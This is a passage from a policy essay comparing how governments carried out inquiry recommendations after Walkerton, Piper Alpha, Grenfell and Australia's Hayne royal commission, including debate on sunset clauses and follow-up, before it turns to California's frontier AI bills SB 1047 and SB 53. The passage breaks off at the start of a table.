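In the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Provincial Government Role in Overseeing Drinking Water Systems*, O'Connor recommended that the environment ministry continue to oversee drinking water. Several parties wanted a semi-independent commission that would work only on drinking water and be further from politics. O'Connor agreed that the ministry had done the job poorly. In 1995 its senior operations managers had said that communal water was not one of their core programmes. But he thought water had no better claim to its own commission than clean air or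 food, and he was reluctant to make large institutional changes without a clear benefit. He proposed a specialist branch within the ministry, with a chief inspector and staff at least as well qualified as the operators they inspected.

O'Connor also had to decide how much to put in the act. Some parties wanted as much detail there as possible, because a government short of money would find an act harder to weaken than a regulation. The later history of American offshore drilling rules supported their argument. O'Connor put the licence and its elements in the act but left water quality standards to regulations, because scientists keep learning about new contaminants and the province would have to update the limits often.

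Ontario at first wanted more study and consultation, which Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Walkerton Inquiry Commission advocates watershed protection planning* called "ludicrous" after a two-year inquiry costing $65 million. The legislature nevertheless passed the *Safe Drinking Water Act, 2002* before the end of that year. According to a provincial summary, the act authorized the government to carry out 50 of the 93 recommendations in the inquiry's second report. From 1 October 2003, laboratories that tested drinking water needed a licence.

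Municipal licences took much longer because nobody had yet written the standard for judging an operator. Some towns had already met an international quality management standard, but the ministry decided that no existing standard suited both large and small systems. The Canadian Standards Association drafted a new one with 21 elements. The ministry held workshops across the province, opened the draft to comment from November 2005 to January 2006, and issued the final version later in 2006. Private accreditation bodies would audit operators against it.

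The ministry then proposed dates for existing systems to apply. The 24 largest municipalities would apply in July and August 2008, and the rest would follow district by district until December 2009, so that neighbouring towns could help one another. A town could begin with a plan covering only part of the standard and would then have a year to submit a full one. The ministry also put off the financial plan because it depended on regulations under a separate act that were not ready.

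On that timetable, the first towns would apply for licences six years after O'Connor recommended them and eight years after the outbreak, though the legislature took only a few months of that time.

Cost does not seem to have been a serious obstacle. According to a media release from the environmental law association (CELA), O'Connor estimated that carrying out all his recommendations would cost each household $7 to $19 a year over ten years in one-off expenses, plus a similar amount in running costs. The licensees were also public bodies with no competitors, and they could not threaten to move to another province.

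### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988 explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, held a 13-month inquiry and made 106 recommendations in November 1990, as Vielvoye (1990) reported. The government accepted all of them, according to *Implementation of Lord Cullen's research and development recommendations*.

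One of Cullen's most important recommendations was to require companies to submit a safety case for each installation. Until then, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991), inspectors had enforced one set of rigid rules on every platform. Under Cullen's system, the operator has to identify the hazards on its own platform and show that it controls them.

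Acceptance of a safety case by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, is in effect a licence. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) explains that, after a transitional period, operating an installation would be unlawful unless HSE had accepted its safety case. The operator had to show that it had adequate management systems and had reduced, or would reduce, the risk to people from major accidents to the lowest level "reasonably practicable". In British law, that roughly means the company must keep making improvements until the next one would cost far more than the extra safety justifies.

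Cullen also wanted a different body to judge offshore safety. The energy department had overseen both oil production and safety, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice. The American offshore regulator had the same conflict before the Deepwater Horizon spill. Britain moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated safety on land.

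Some of the work began before any new law. Hansard (1992), the record of parliamentary debates and written answers, shows that the energy department wrote to companies immediately after Cullen reported and asked them to act on whatever did not need legislation. The HSE asked for progress reports in July 1991, and by January 1992 every offshore operator had replied.

The HSE consulted on draft regulations the following month, according to Barrell's *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992). The government made the regulations in November 1992, using powers in the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, and they took effect on 31 May 1993. Parliament did not have to debate a licensing bill, although it had also passed a short Offshore Safety Act in 1992 that widened the purposes of the 1974 act offshore. Existing installations had until 30 November 1995 to get their safety cases accepted. By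 March 1996 ministers had made four sets of offshore safety regulations in response to Cullen (Hansard 1996).

The industry had asked for much of this. The operators' association had proposed a single safety regulator and formal safety assessments to the inquiry, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*. The association's director general said operators would spend £750 million on safety measures between the disaster and the end of 1990, two years before the regulations existed.

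The HSE estimated that complying with the regulations would cost companies between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, at the low end of its forecast of £1.2 billion to £2 billion. It also found evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, but this evidence came from risk calculations in a limited number of safety cases, so it is weaker than a fall in actual accidents would be.

The HSE was evaluating its own regulations, but it hired researchers linked to Aberdeen University to interview managers and had no part in choosing the companies. Managers generally supported the safety case. Nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Of the other twelve, ten said the main influence was Cullen's report. Companies may have improved in response to the report because they knew regulations were coming, so the survey can't clearly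 separate the report's effect from that of the regulations.

In *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change*, Shepheard counts Piper Alpha among the successes of British inquiries and notes that the accident has not been repeated. Disasters on that scale are rare with or without safety cases, so this record is encouraging but doesn't prove much on its own.

### Grenfell Tower and the licensing of contractors

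The fire at Grenfell Tower on 14 June 2017 killed 72 people. Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in 2022, before the inquiry had finished. Under the act, construction or major refurbishment of a "higher-risk" building cannot start until a new Building Safety Regulator approves it. Higher-risk buildings are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high and contain at least two homes, according to Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026).

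Britain already required permission for each project when the inquiry published its final report in September 2024. The inquiry recommended that the principal contractor, the company in charge of the building work, also need a licence to work on higher-risk buildings. A director or senior manager would have to promise personally to take all reasonable care that the finished building was safe. A new construction regulator would run the scheme and take over functions then split among several bodies.

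The UK government replied to the inquiry in February 2025 with its *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025). It accepted 49 of the 58 recommendations in full and nine in principle, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Government Response to Grenfell Phase 2 Report* (2025). Ministers accepted contractor licensing in full, but they still had to work out with the industry how a scheme could operate and when it would start, as The Construction Index's *Government ponders licensing dilemmas* reported. They accepted the single regulator only in principle, partly because they thought testing and certifying construction products would give it a conflict of interest.

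The government has since given more detail about the licence but has not fixed its terms. A contractor might have to meet criteria based on its existing legal duties, and could lose the licence if it failed to comply with building regulations. In February 2026, the UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response One Year On* said that a review of those duties would report in the autumn and help to shape the scheme. The government also asked the industry and residents for evidence, in a call that closed in August. Tresham, a construction lawyer, says a wider strategy for the building professions is due in spring 2027.

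The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) on the construction industry still lists contractor licensing as in progress. The government will count the recommendation as complete once the review is finished and "we have a plan to introduce licensing", so it could do so before any contractor needs a licence. It applies a stricter test to the recommendation for a single regulator, which will count as complete only once the regulator exists.

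In July 2026 the government confirmed that it would legislate for the regulator when parliamentary time allowed, and Tresham reports that implementation is not expected before 2028. The government plans to build on the Building Safety Regulator, which became independent of the HSE in January 2026 without gaining new powers. Across all parts of the inquiry, the government had completed 30 of 61 outstanding recommendations by September and expects to finish the rest by the end of 2029, according to the summary in its *Progress report September 2026* (2026).

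A building safety bill reached Parliament on 14 October 2026, but it deals mainly with removing unsafe cladding from existing buildings. HCR Law's *The New Building Safety Bill* (2026) does not list contractor licensing among the bill's measures. A committee of MPs was due to finish examining the bill by 8 December, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Remediation Bill* (2026).

Disclosure has not clearly fared better than licensing after Grenfell. The inquiry also recommended a law requiring manufacturers to provide, on request, all the test results behind their claims about how a product behaves in a fire. The government accepted this only in principle. It has consulted on wider product reforms, but the disclosure law, like licensing, is still waiting for parliamentary time.

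### Why two schemes took effect and one is still a plan

| | Walkerton | Piper Alpha | Grenfell Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | May 2002 | November 1990 | September 2024 |
| Legal basis | New act, 2002 | Regulations of 1992 under a 1974 act | None yet for contractor licensing |
| Deadline for existing firms | Applications due 2008–2009 | November 1995 | Not set |
| Existing regulator | Environment ministry | HSE, after a transfer from the energy department | Building Safety Regulator, but the proposed single regulator does not exist |
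| Agreed technical standard | Partly; the operator standard took until 2006 | General test; each operator supplied the detail | Not yet for contractors |
| Countable licensees | Yes, municipal water systems | Yes, platforms and mobile rigs | Less clearly |
| Industry's position | Municipalities wanted more consultation | Had proposed formal safety assessments | Broad welcome, with worries about speed |
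| New primary legislation | Needed and passed | Not needed for the safety case rules | Needed for the single regulator |

Needing a new act gives a government an easy reason to wait, but it doesn't fully explain the difference, since Ontario needed one and passed it within the year. British ministers could avoid needing one after Piper Alpha. They have less freedom after Grenfell because the inquiry recommended a licensing scheme run by a body that does not yet exist. They could perhaps have the Building Safety Regulator run the scheme at first and transfer it later, much as Britain made the HSE responsible for the safety case regime instead of setting up a new agency.

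The technical standard seems to matter more. Ontario had an act, a regulator and a list of licensees, but still took about four years to reach a standard for operators. The safety case avoided most of this delay because the regulations set a general test and left each company to show how its platform met it. A similar approach would be harder for contractors. An engineer can examine a platform, but an official licensing a builder has to predict how well the firm will manage projects it hasn't started, with subcontractors it may not have hired.

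Licensing is also easier when the regulator knows exactly who the licensees are. Ontario could start with the 24 largest municipalities, and the HSE could set one deadline for every existing installation. Construction licensees are harder to identify because firms open and close, and a company that builds offices this year may bid for a tower block next year.

The offshore industry's support probably sped up the reforms, since companies started spending money before the law required it. Construction firms have been less enthusiastic. They welcomed the government's response in 2025 but warned of disruption if tighter controls came too fast, according to Building's *New 'super-regulator' to be introduced from 2028*. Judith Hackitt, who led a government review of building safety after the fire, has accused the industry of "wilful non-cooperation". She contrasted it with the chemical industry,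 where, in her account, companies worked together to improve safety after the 1974 Flixborough disaster without waiting for regulators.

It is too early to call contractor licensing a failure. By December 2026, 27 months had passed since the inquiry's final report. At the same point after the earlier inquiries, Britain had made its offshore regulations but not yet brought them into force, and Ontario was licensing laboratories but not waterworks. The contractor scheme is behind both, but it could still match Ontario's timetable for municipal licences.

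These cases show that governments sometimes accept licensing, with or without a new statute, but not how often they do. Each was included because an inquiry proposed licensing, and in each case the government accepted, so there is no rejected proposal for comparison. Piper Alpha is also a famous success. Shepheard counted 68 British inquiries since 1990, which together made more than 2,600 recommendations, and called their record of producing change "patchy".

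Three cases also cannot show which of the five conditions matters most. Several conditions favoured quick action after Piper Alpha, so any of them, or the combination, could explain the speed of the response. The best available check is the Deepwater Horizon commission, which recommended a safety case for the same industry, but the recommendation was not adopted. American companies were much less willing to accept new rules, which fits the idea that the industry's position matters, but the American political system also has more veto points than the Westminster-style systems in which all three proposals were accepted.

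### Do licences protect the firms that already have them?

The main economic objection to licensing is that it protects firms already in the market and slows the entry of new ones. Suppose preparing an application costs £400,000 whatever the size of the firm. That would be 0.2% of yearly revenue for a contractor with revenue of £200 million, but 10% for one with £4 million. The smaller firm might give up, even if it would have built safely. The larger one would then face less competition and could raise its prices. It might also lobby for a more demanding licence, since each new requirement would hurt its smaller rivals more.

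The offshore survey supports the first part of this argument. Many managers found preparing a safety case and getting it accepted too bureaucratic, and the researchers noted this was a particular problem for smaller companies. One manager complained of having to write a separate safety case for each of several installations even though some were identical. Drilling companies doubted that rules written after a fire on a large production platform made sense for their rigs. Companies often lacked the staff or expertise to do the risk calculations and hired consultants, an expense large firms can afford more easily.

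However, the survey covered only companies already operating, so it could record that small operators found the paperwork heavy, but not how many firms never entered the North Sea because of it. That number would be the best evidence for the objection, but it is hard to collect in any industry because firms that stay out leave few records.

The oil companies may also have supported the reforms partly because newcomers would struggle to afford an expensive safety system. But existing operators had to bring old platforms up to the new standard, at a cost of more than a billion pounds. They may also have preferred safety cases to detailed rules telling them what to do. Managers' most common worry about the new regime was a return to such rules, which suggests that they valued the freedom to design their own safety measures.

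A licence is meant to keep some firms out of a market, such as unsafe builders of tower blocks. The objection that licensing reduces entry is strongest when getting a licence depends on something other than safety, such as the ability to produce long documents, because this keeps out competent small firms along with dangerous ones.

The concern that licensing harms competition is much weaker for waterworks. A town normally has one public water system, and nobody is planning to build another. Ontario's scheme could therefore do little harm to competition among suppliers, though it could still burden small towns. The concern applies more to laboratories and to the outside companies that run waterworks, because they do compete.

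Where competition matters, a legislature can limit the harm from licensing through design choices it has to make anyway. It can require a licence only for the most dangerous work. Under the current British proposal, a contractor would need one for a tower block but not for an ordinary house. Officials can also reduce the paperwork for small applicants, as Ontario did by letting municipalities start with a partial plan. They can do the same for routine jobs. According to Tresham, the British government has consulted on dropping some procedures for routine telecoms work on higher-risk buildings.

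How a licensing law treats existing firms probably matters most. A law that exempts them gives them a lasting advantage, because only newcomers have to meet the new standard. Britain gave existing offshore installations until November 1995, after which every installation, old or new, needed an accepted safety case. Incumbents still had the advantage of size and experience, but not an exemption. Including existing firms makes a bill harder to pass, since the firms with the most to lose already have lobbyists, and a legislature that needs their support will be tempted to exempt them.

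## After acceptance: delay, dilution, repeal and follow-up

In 2025 the British government accepted a recommendation to license contractors, but acceptance alone placed no new duty on builders. In practice, companies face a new duty only after lawmakers pass a statute, officials write the detailed rules, and the government funds enforcement. Later governments can then change or repeal the law. Companies that opposed a recommendation can reopen the argument at each of these stages, usually when far fewer people are paying attention.

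The weakest form of acceptance is acceptance in principle, in which ministers agree with the aim of a recommendation without promising the measure itself. In 2014 a House of Lords committee reviewed the Inquiries Act, and the government of the day promised several of the changes it recommended. One would have let an inquiry take written evidence directly from a witness instead of through the witness's solicitor. Ten years later a second Lords committee found that the problem remained and recommended the change again. Ministers said in the Cabinet Office's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) that they were minded to accept it in principle. They gave the same answer on three other changes that the government had promised in 2014.

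A recommendation can also lose its effect after it becomes law. Suppose a legislature decides to license pesticide plants like the one in the earlier example, and tells an agency to write the safety standard within two years. The agency may miss the deadline without penalty, as CISA did with its cyber reporting rule. If the agency needs forty inspectors to visit every plant once a year and the legislature pays for ten, it will reach each plant once every four years. It may decide that only plants storing more than fifty tonnes of gas need a licence, which would leave out a plant with forty. The legislature may later exempt small companies or repeal the act. Unless the act is repealed, the government can still say it carried out the recommendation.

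### The Hayne royal commission

In December 2017 the Australian government set up a royal commission into misconduct by banks, insurers, financial advisers and superannuation funds, which manage Australians' pension savings. Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, led it and made 76 recommendations. The government published his report on 4 February 2019, three days after receiving it, and promised to act on all 76. According to The Star's *Highlights of Australia's bank inquiry* (2019), the commission also referred 24 cases of misconduct to regulators.

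A promise to act on Hayne's recommendations is weaker than a promise to implement them. Ministers said they had enacted more than 80% of the recommendations. Bird (2021), in *Banking their winnings*, compared the government's record with its original commitments and found that it had abandoned, significantly weakened or not yet fully implemented more than half. The weakened measures included those on mortgage brokers' pay, unsolicited selling and the disciplining of financial advisers, and each threatened the way some firms made their money. The government fully implemented Hayne's recommendations on insurers and superannuation funds, which lobbied later or less successfully.

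The mortgage brokers started lobbying before Hayne had even reported. They arranged 59% of Australian home loans and claimed to act for borrowers, but the lenders paid them, partly through commissions that continued for years after the sale. Hayne made four recommendations on brokers:

- a legal duty to act in the borrower's best interests
- fees paid by the borrower, not the lender
- regulation under the same law as financial advisers
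- a working group led by the Treasury to monitor and adjust the fees.

The government enacted the first, but by August 2021 it had abandoned, reversed or postponed the others. It banned "conflicted remuneration", but according to Bird, the legal definition didn't necessarily cover the commissions Hayne wanted to end. The brokers said borrower-paid fees would destroy small businesses. There was also a reasonable worry that the fees would reduce competition, since borrowers who had to pay a broker might go straight to a big bank instead.

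Hayne recommended no change to the rules that had required banks since 2009 to check that borrowers could afford their home loans. The government agreed, then announced in September 2020 that it would repeal most of the rules to help credit flow during the pandemic. The Treasury had told Hayne that they had no material effect on the overall availability of credit. The Senate acted as a veto point and protected Hayne's recommendation by blocking the repeal. Responsible lending was still among the regulator's categories for reporting breaches in June 2026.

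Other counts from 2021 differ. A legal group quoted in nestegg's *Consumers let down by government failures on the banking RC* said that after two years the government had implemented fewer than half of the 76 recommendations and abandoned four. Kendell (2021), in *What progress has been made since the royal commission?*, reported a Treasury update that used a shorter list and marked 26 of 40 as complete. Such counts do not show how closely the completed measures matched what Hayne had recommended.

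### Executive accountability and breach reporting in 2026

Since 2018 Australian law had held senior bankers responsible for particular parts of their bank's business, so that after a failure the regulator would know who should have prevented it. Hayne wanted the same for insurers and superannuation funds. The government's first proposal for this, in January 2020, included fines of up to A$1.5 million for individual executives. The government withdrew that proposal after consultation, and its July 2021 draft left out the individual fines. Firms could still be fined, and regulators could still disqualify executives. Bird saw dropping the individual fines as a major concession to the banks.

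The minister signed the final rules for the Financial Accountability Regime on 5 March 2024, according to InvestorDaily's *Government finalises minister rules to commence FAR regime*. CHOICE's *Did the banking royal commission change anything?* reported that the rules were due to take effect ten days later, five years after Hayne's report. The regime applied first to banks, then to the other industries in 2025.

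By the middle of 2026, the two regulators that run the Financial Accountability Regime (FAR), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) and the prudential regulator, APRA, had announced plans to reduce reporting on about 4,500 executives (ASIC, 2026). Firms would leave some details out of their accountability maps, which show who is responsible for what, and would need to update them at most half as often. APRA's *Consultation on streamlining FAR administration* (2026) gives early 2027 as the planned start. The Labor government, which replaced Morrison's conservative coalition in 2022, wants to go further by amending the act. Under the Australian Government's *Whole-of-Government Regulatory Reform Agenda*, firms would no longer have to submit the maps routinely or report low-value breaches.

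None of this removes an executive's responsibilities, and some of the paperwork probably did little good. But a map of responsibilities that a bank produces only on request is most useful after something has gone wrong, because regulators will find it harder to notice beforehand that nobody is in charge of, say, checking fees.

ASIC has also relaxed breach reporting. Since October 2021, legislation responding to Hayne has required financial firms and lenders to report to ASIC any significant breach of their core legal duties. In June 2025 ASIC exempted certain breaches that affect no more than ten customers and cost them no more than A$1,000 in total. For example, a lender that misleads eight customers about a fee, costing them A$900 in total, need not report the breach if it fixes the problem within six weeks. ASIC had first proposed limits of five customers and A$500, but doubled both after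 hearing from the industry.

ASIC (2025) thought the exemptions were likely to reduce reports significantly. ASIC's *Reportable situations data dashboard* (2026) shows only a small fall, from 12,001 in the year to June 2025 to 11,838 in the year after. Reports had fallen much more, by 27%, in the year to June 2024, partly because firms had begun grouping similar breaches into one report, according to Dew's *ASIC details financial advice breach reports FY24* (2024). The exemptions may have had a larger effect than the latest fall suggests, because the number of financial services licensees that reported rose from 930 to 1,195 in the latest year. That was still only 18% of all licensees, compared with 76% of the largest ones. Small firms may break fewer rules or may just report less, and ASIC does not verify what they submit.

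The public cannot see which firms the reports are about. In 2025, ASIC proposed publishing the data by firm. According to Professional Planner's *Breach reporting dashboard leaves misconduct shrouded in mystery* (2025), the Financial Services Council, an industry body, warned that this could encourage under-reporting, and a stockbrokers' association argued that ASIC had no authority to name and shame. ASIC decided to publish only industry totals, citing concerns that the reporting system was not yet mature, but went ahead with publishing complaints data by firm.

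The worry about under-reporting is serious because the system depends on firms reporting themselves. But the legislation was meant partly to make firms more accountable, and an industry total puts little pressure on any one of them. The duty still has some force because ASIC has the individual reports and can act on them.

### Romano and Coffee on laws made after a crash

The trimming of Hayne's reforms may have been a sensible correction or the result of successful lobbying. Law professors Roberta Romano of Yale and John Coffee of Columbia disagree about whether flawed reforms or the lobbying that weakens reforms is the greater danger after a crisis.

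In *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, Romano traces the costly implementation of the Dodd-Frank Act to its political origins. Romano argues that legislators in a hurry take up ready-made proposals that may have little to do with the cause of the crash. A bad law is then hard to repair, because any change must get past the same veto points that make laws hard to pass. Romano proposes a sunset clause, which gives the law an expiry date, with an expert review of the evidence before legislators vote on renewal.

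In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee starts from the economist Mancur Olson's idea that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. If a rule costs ten banks $100 million each, every one of them has reason to hire lobbyists. If it saves ten million savers $200 each, the public gains twice as much as the banks lose, but hardly any saver will write to a senator about $200. A crash makes the savers angry enough for an ambitious politician to organise them, and reform passes. When the anger fades, the banks regain their advantage. Half-hearted implementation comes first, then weak enforcement, and eventually legislators cut the law back. Coffee calls this rise and fall the "regulatory sine curve".

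*The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) traces what had happened by 2018 to parts of Dodd-Frank and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

| Provision | Original aim | What had happened by 2018 | Whose account fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley: internal controls | Auditors check companies' safeguards against false accounts | Relaxed in 2006; newer, smaller companies exempted in 2012 | Romano's |
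| Dodd-Frank: bankers' bonuses | Limit pay that rewards dangerous risks | Draft rules of 2011 and 2016 never adopted | Coffee's |
| Dodd-Frank: large banks | Stricter supervision above $50 billion in assets | Threshold raised to $250 billion | Both |
| Dodd-Frank: Volcker rule | Stop banks trading on their own account | In force from 2015; small banks exempted and looser tests proposed | Both |

The auditing rule is good evidence for Romano's view, and Coffee agrees that it cost smaller companies too much. However, the statute required auditors only to attest to management's own assessment of its controls. The new accounting oversight board imposed the full audit requirement in 2004 and relaxed its standard two years later. Regulators and Congress corrected the mistake without a sunset clause, which supports Coffee's claim that the real flaws in these laws tend to get fixed fairly quickly.

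Bankers' bonuses are the clearest support for Coffee's argument. At the largest banks, later draft rules would have delayed up to 60% of senior executives' bonuses for four years, so that a bank could withhold the money if a deal went bad. Regulators also had to decide which other staff could endanger a bank. Traders were obvious candidates because a fairly junior one had lost $7.2 billion at Société Générale in 2008. The 2011 draft let each large bank's board decide who counted, which gave banks a reason to name as few people as possible. Even this version never took effect, whereas regulators who were merely correcting errors would have tried a rule and then revised it.

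The threshold for large banks is harder to judge. Coffee thinks that $50 billion was probably too low and that $250 billion may be too high. He notes that Countrywide, the biggest subprime mortgage lender before the crisis, would have fallen between the two. Silicon Valley Bank also fell between them, with about $209 billion in assets shortly before it failed in March 2023. Its failure makes the higher threshold look less safe, though it doesn't prove that the old one would have saved the bank.

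Romano better explains how weak provisions get into a law, while Coffee better explains which provisions disappear. On Romano's account, bad rules should survive, but the auditing rule soon changed. The rules that eroded most were ones that well-organised firms disliked, whether or not good evidence supported them. The repeated delays to hedge fund reporting fit this pattern, as does what happened to Hayne's recommendations on brokers. But Coffee chose his Dodd-Frank examples because he thought deregulation might have gone too far in those areas, so they can't show how much of the act eroded.

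Coffee also found that Europe had been slower than the United States to adopt reforms after 2008 and to retreat from them. No single election can change who controls the European Union, whereas one party can win both Congress and the presidency. Reform is therefore harder to pass and harder to undo in a system with many independent decision-makers.

### What a sunset clause would do

A sunset clause means that a law's supporters, rather than its opponents, have to pass a new bill. In the earlier example, a bill with a 70% chance at each of five steps had about a 17% chance of passing. On those odds, a permanent law has about an 83% chance of surviving a repeal bill, while a law with a sunset clause has about a 17% chance of being renewed. If Coffee is right, the renewal vote will also come when public interest is low and the industry has recovered its influence.

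Those odds are only illustrative, and legislators often renew laws. Congress put expiry dates on parts of the Patriot Act and renewed those provisions several times before letting three surveillance powers lapse in 2020. But those powers had strong supporters inside the government. A disclosure duty that gives millions of people a small benefit each may have nobody to campaign for its renewal.

Legislators could keep much of the benefit of Romano's proposal by requiring a review of the law without setting a date for the law to expire. After five years, for example, the agency would have to publish what the law had cost and whether it had worked, and the law would stay in force while legislators considered the findings. They might ignore the review, which is the best argument for a real deadline. As a compromise, they could let only the most arbitrary details expire, such as a size threshold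 that Congress chose in a hurry.

### When a recommendation is better left alone

The UK House of Lords committee report *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes being repeated* (2024) calls any failure to implement an inquiry's recommendations inexcusable, particularly when the government has accepted them. Witnesses told the committee that later deaths at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire might have been less likely if the government had acted on a 2001 inquiry into deaths at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. They also said that the Grenfell fire might never have happened if changes recommended after an earlier London tower block fire, at Lakanal House, had been made.

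Both claims are plausible but uncertain, and the rule the committee drew from them is too broad. Ireton points out that a government can have good reasons to reject a recommendation, or to abandon an accepted one that has become impossible to carry out, as long as it explains itself. A commission may misjudge the cost of a measure, as the oversight board did with its auditing standard. A regulator may find a cheaper way to the same result, or the technology may change.

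There can also be too many recommendations. The Mid Staffordshire inquiry made 290. Ireton cites a 2024 report by England's health safety investigators, which found that hospitals received so many safety recommendations that they struggled to prioritise them. The recommendations overlapped, sometimes contradicted one another and often lacked costings. A hospital may be safer if it properly carries out the ten most important recommendations than if it half-implements fifty.

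New evidence that a measure would not work is a good reason to drop it, and so is an objection that was already sound when the report came out. If all that has changed is that voters have lost interest, the original case for the measure still stands. The Australian government's case for repealing the lending rules was weak by this standard, because its own Treasury had already said the rules did not hold back credit.

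### Making governments answer

Follow-up in Britain has depended largely on whether somebody chooses to do it. The Institute for Government found in 2017 that parliamentary select committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries held since 1990. Following up takes a lot of work. The institute later counted 3,175 recommendations from 54 inquiries between 1990 and 2024, or about 59 each. Committee members and their staff also change, and one inquiry's recommendations may concern several departments, each with its own committee.

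The simplest remedy is a legal duty to respond. The government could still reject recommendations, but it would have to explain why, and say which ones it accepts, who will carry them out and by when. The Lords committees of 2014 and 2024 both wanted a response within three months and yearly progress reports after that. The 2024 committee did not ask for a statutory duty on public bodies, which disappointed many campaigners. The government reasonably replied that six months was more realistic, because departments have to cost proposals and agree on them. Australian ministers responded to Hayne in three days, which left little time to work out what they were committing to.

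Some inquiries have used their legal powers to follow up on their recommendations before closing. The inquiry into child sexual abuse in England and Wales gave institutions six months to publish plans and could compel witness statements from those that did not. The inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing called officials back to hearings to explain their progress. The chair of the Infected Blood Inquiry delayed its formal closure so he could keep pressing the government to respond. Ireton notes, however, that the Grenfell chair declined to hold progress hearings because he saw no express power to do so. These powers end when an inquiry closes, and a licensing law may take years longer to pass.

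The 2024 Lords committee's main proposal was a permanent Public Inquiries Committee of Parliament. It would track accepted recommendations, question ministers and look for failures common to several inquiries. The government accepted six of the committee's nine recommendations, as the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025) reported. All six concerned guidance and good practice, and none needed a new law. The government said the proposed committee was a matter for Parliament, which had not set one up by September 2025.

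The government has made some progress since. In a written answer in March 2026, Baroness Anderson told the Lords that it had launched a public tracker of inquiry recommendations and changed the Ministerial Code so that ministers get expert advice before setting up an inquiry. A promised handbook was still to come, and she did not mention the parliamentary committee. According to Mondaq, the Hillsborough bill would impose a duty of candour on officials and some private contractors, backed by criminal penalties. That should help inquiries find out what happened, but it would not ensure that anyone acts on their reports.

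A tracker makes it easier to see when a department hasn't responded, but it relies on departments to report their own progress. In January 2025 the Scottish government said that a group of ministers overseeing pandemic planning would meet every six months. Its July 2026 update, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), says that the group received a written report early that year "in lieu of a meeting", and gives no date for the next one. Honest updates like this are useful, but only if someone reads them and objects when the government falls short of its commitments.

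Australia has tried giving that job to an independent implementation monitor. After bushfires killed 173 people in the state of Victoria in 2009, a royal commission recommended appointing one. The monitor worked with a team of four and reported to the state parliament every year. He inspected sites instead of accepting written assurances, and raised delays with a named official in each department before criticising anyone in public. Ireton reports that some monitors have led governments to carry out every recommendation they accepted.

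This is impressive, though the evidence comes partly from the former bushfires monitor, and the figure excludes recommendations that governments rejected at the start. Monitoring also seems to work best for recommendations that public bodies can carry out themselves. Monitors cannot make a legislature pass a licensing bill, although they can report that a minister has not introduced one.

Former commissioners can follow up on their recommendations without any official role. Sir Michael Bichard, who investigated police failures before the murder of two girls in the English town of Soham, announced that he would reconvene his inquiry after six months to check on progress, and the government agreed. Alexis Jay, who chaired the child sexual abuse inquiry, proposed a small independent group to keep monitoring its recommendations but got no reply. Serving judges usually stay out of follow-up to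 avoid being drawn into politics. The American oil spill commissioners did not need permission to publish their report cards, but Congress mostly ignored the bad grades.

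## State laws on frontier AI: from expert report to disclosure duties

In California, an expert report on frontier AI published in June 2025 led to Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed little more than three months later, on 29 September. No disaster prompted the law. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. All three laws require disclosure and incident reporting, but none requires a licence, so a developer can train and release a model without official approval.

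### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislators had passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to give their safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to turn their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. An earlier version went further, proposing a new enforcement department, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported.

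Even SB 1047 was not a licensing bill, because nobody would have had to approve a model before its release. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, described most of its requirements as developers having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

Much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and said this could give the public a false sense of security. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which California Compute's *SB 1047 Veto* treats as a concession to the bill's supporters. He committed to working with legislators, technology experts and academics on another approach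 (Office of the Governor of California, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*), and then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

### What the working group recommended

The working group was what Tama calls an agenda commission, because the governor set it up without a crisis. It published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. Industry, academia and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them.

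The group reasoned that if a government regulates early, on thin evidence, its rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm. It therefore proposed making companies produce the evidence. It pointed to tobacco and oil companies, which knew more about the dangers of their products than they told the public. Some respondents thought this comparison unfair because AI companies already published safety reports voluntarily.

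The group also argued that tests and forecasts count as evidence, not just casualties. Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. Some of the group's most striking evidence came from AI companies. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons.

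The group praised American pesticide rules, under which officials evaluate a product's toxicity, but it did not recommend similar rules or a licence for AI. Its advice covered five areas, and SB 53 followed some of it more closely than the rest.

| Area | Working group's advice | SB 53 | Result |
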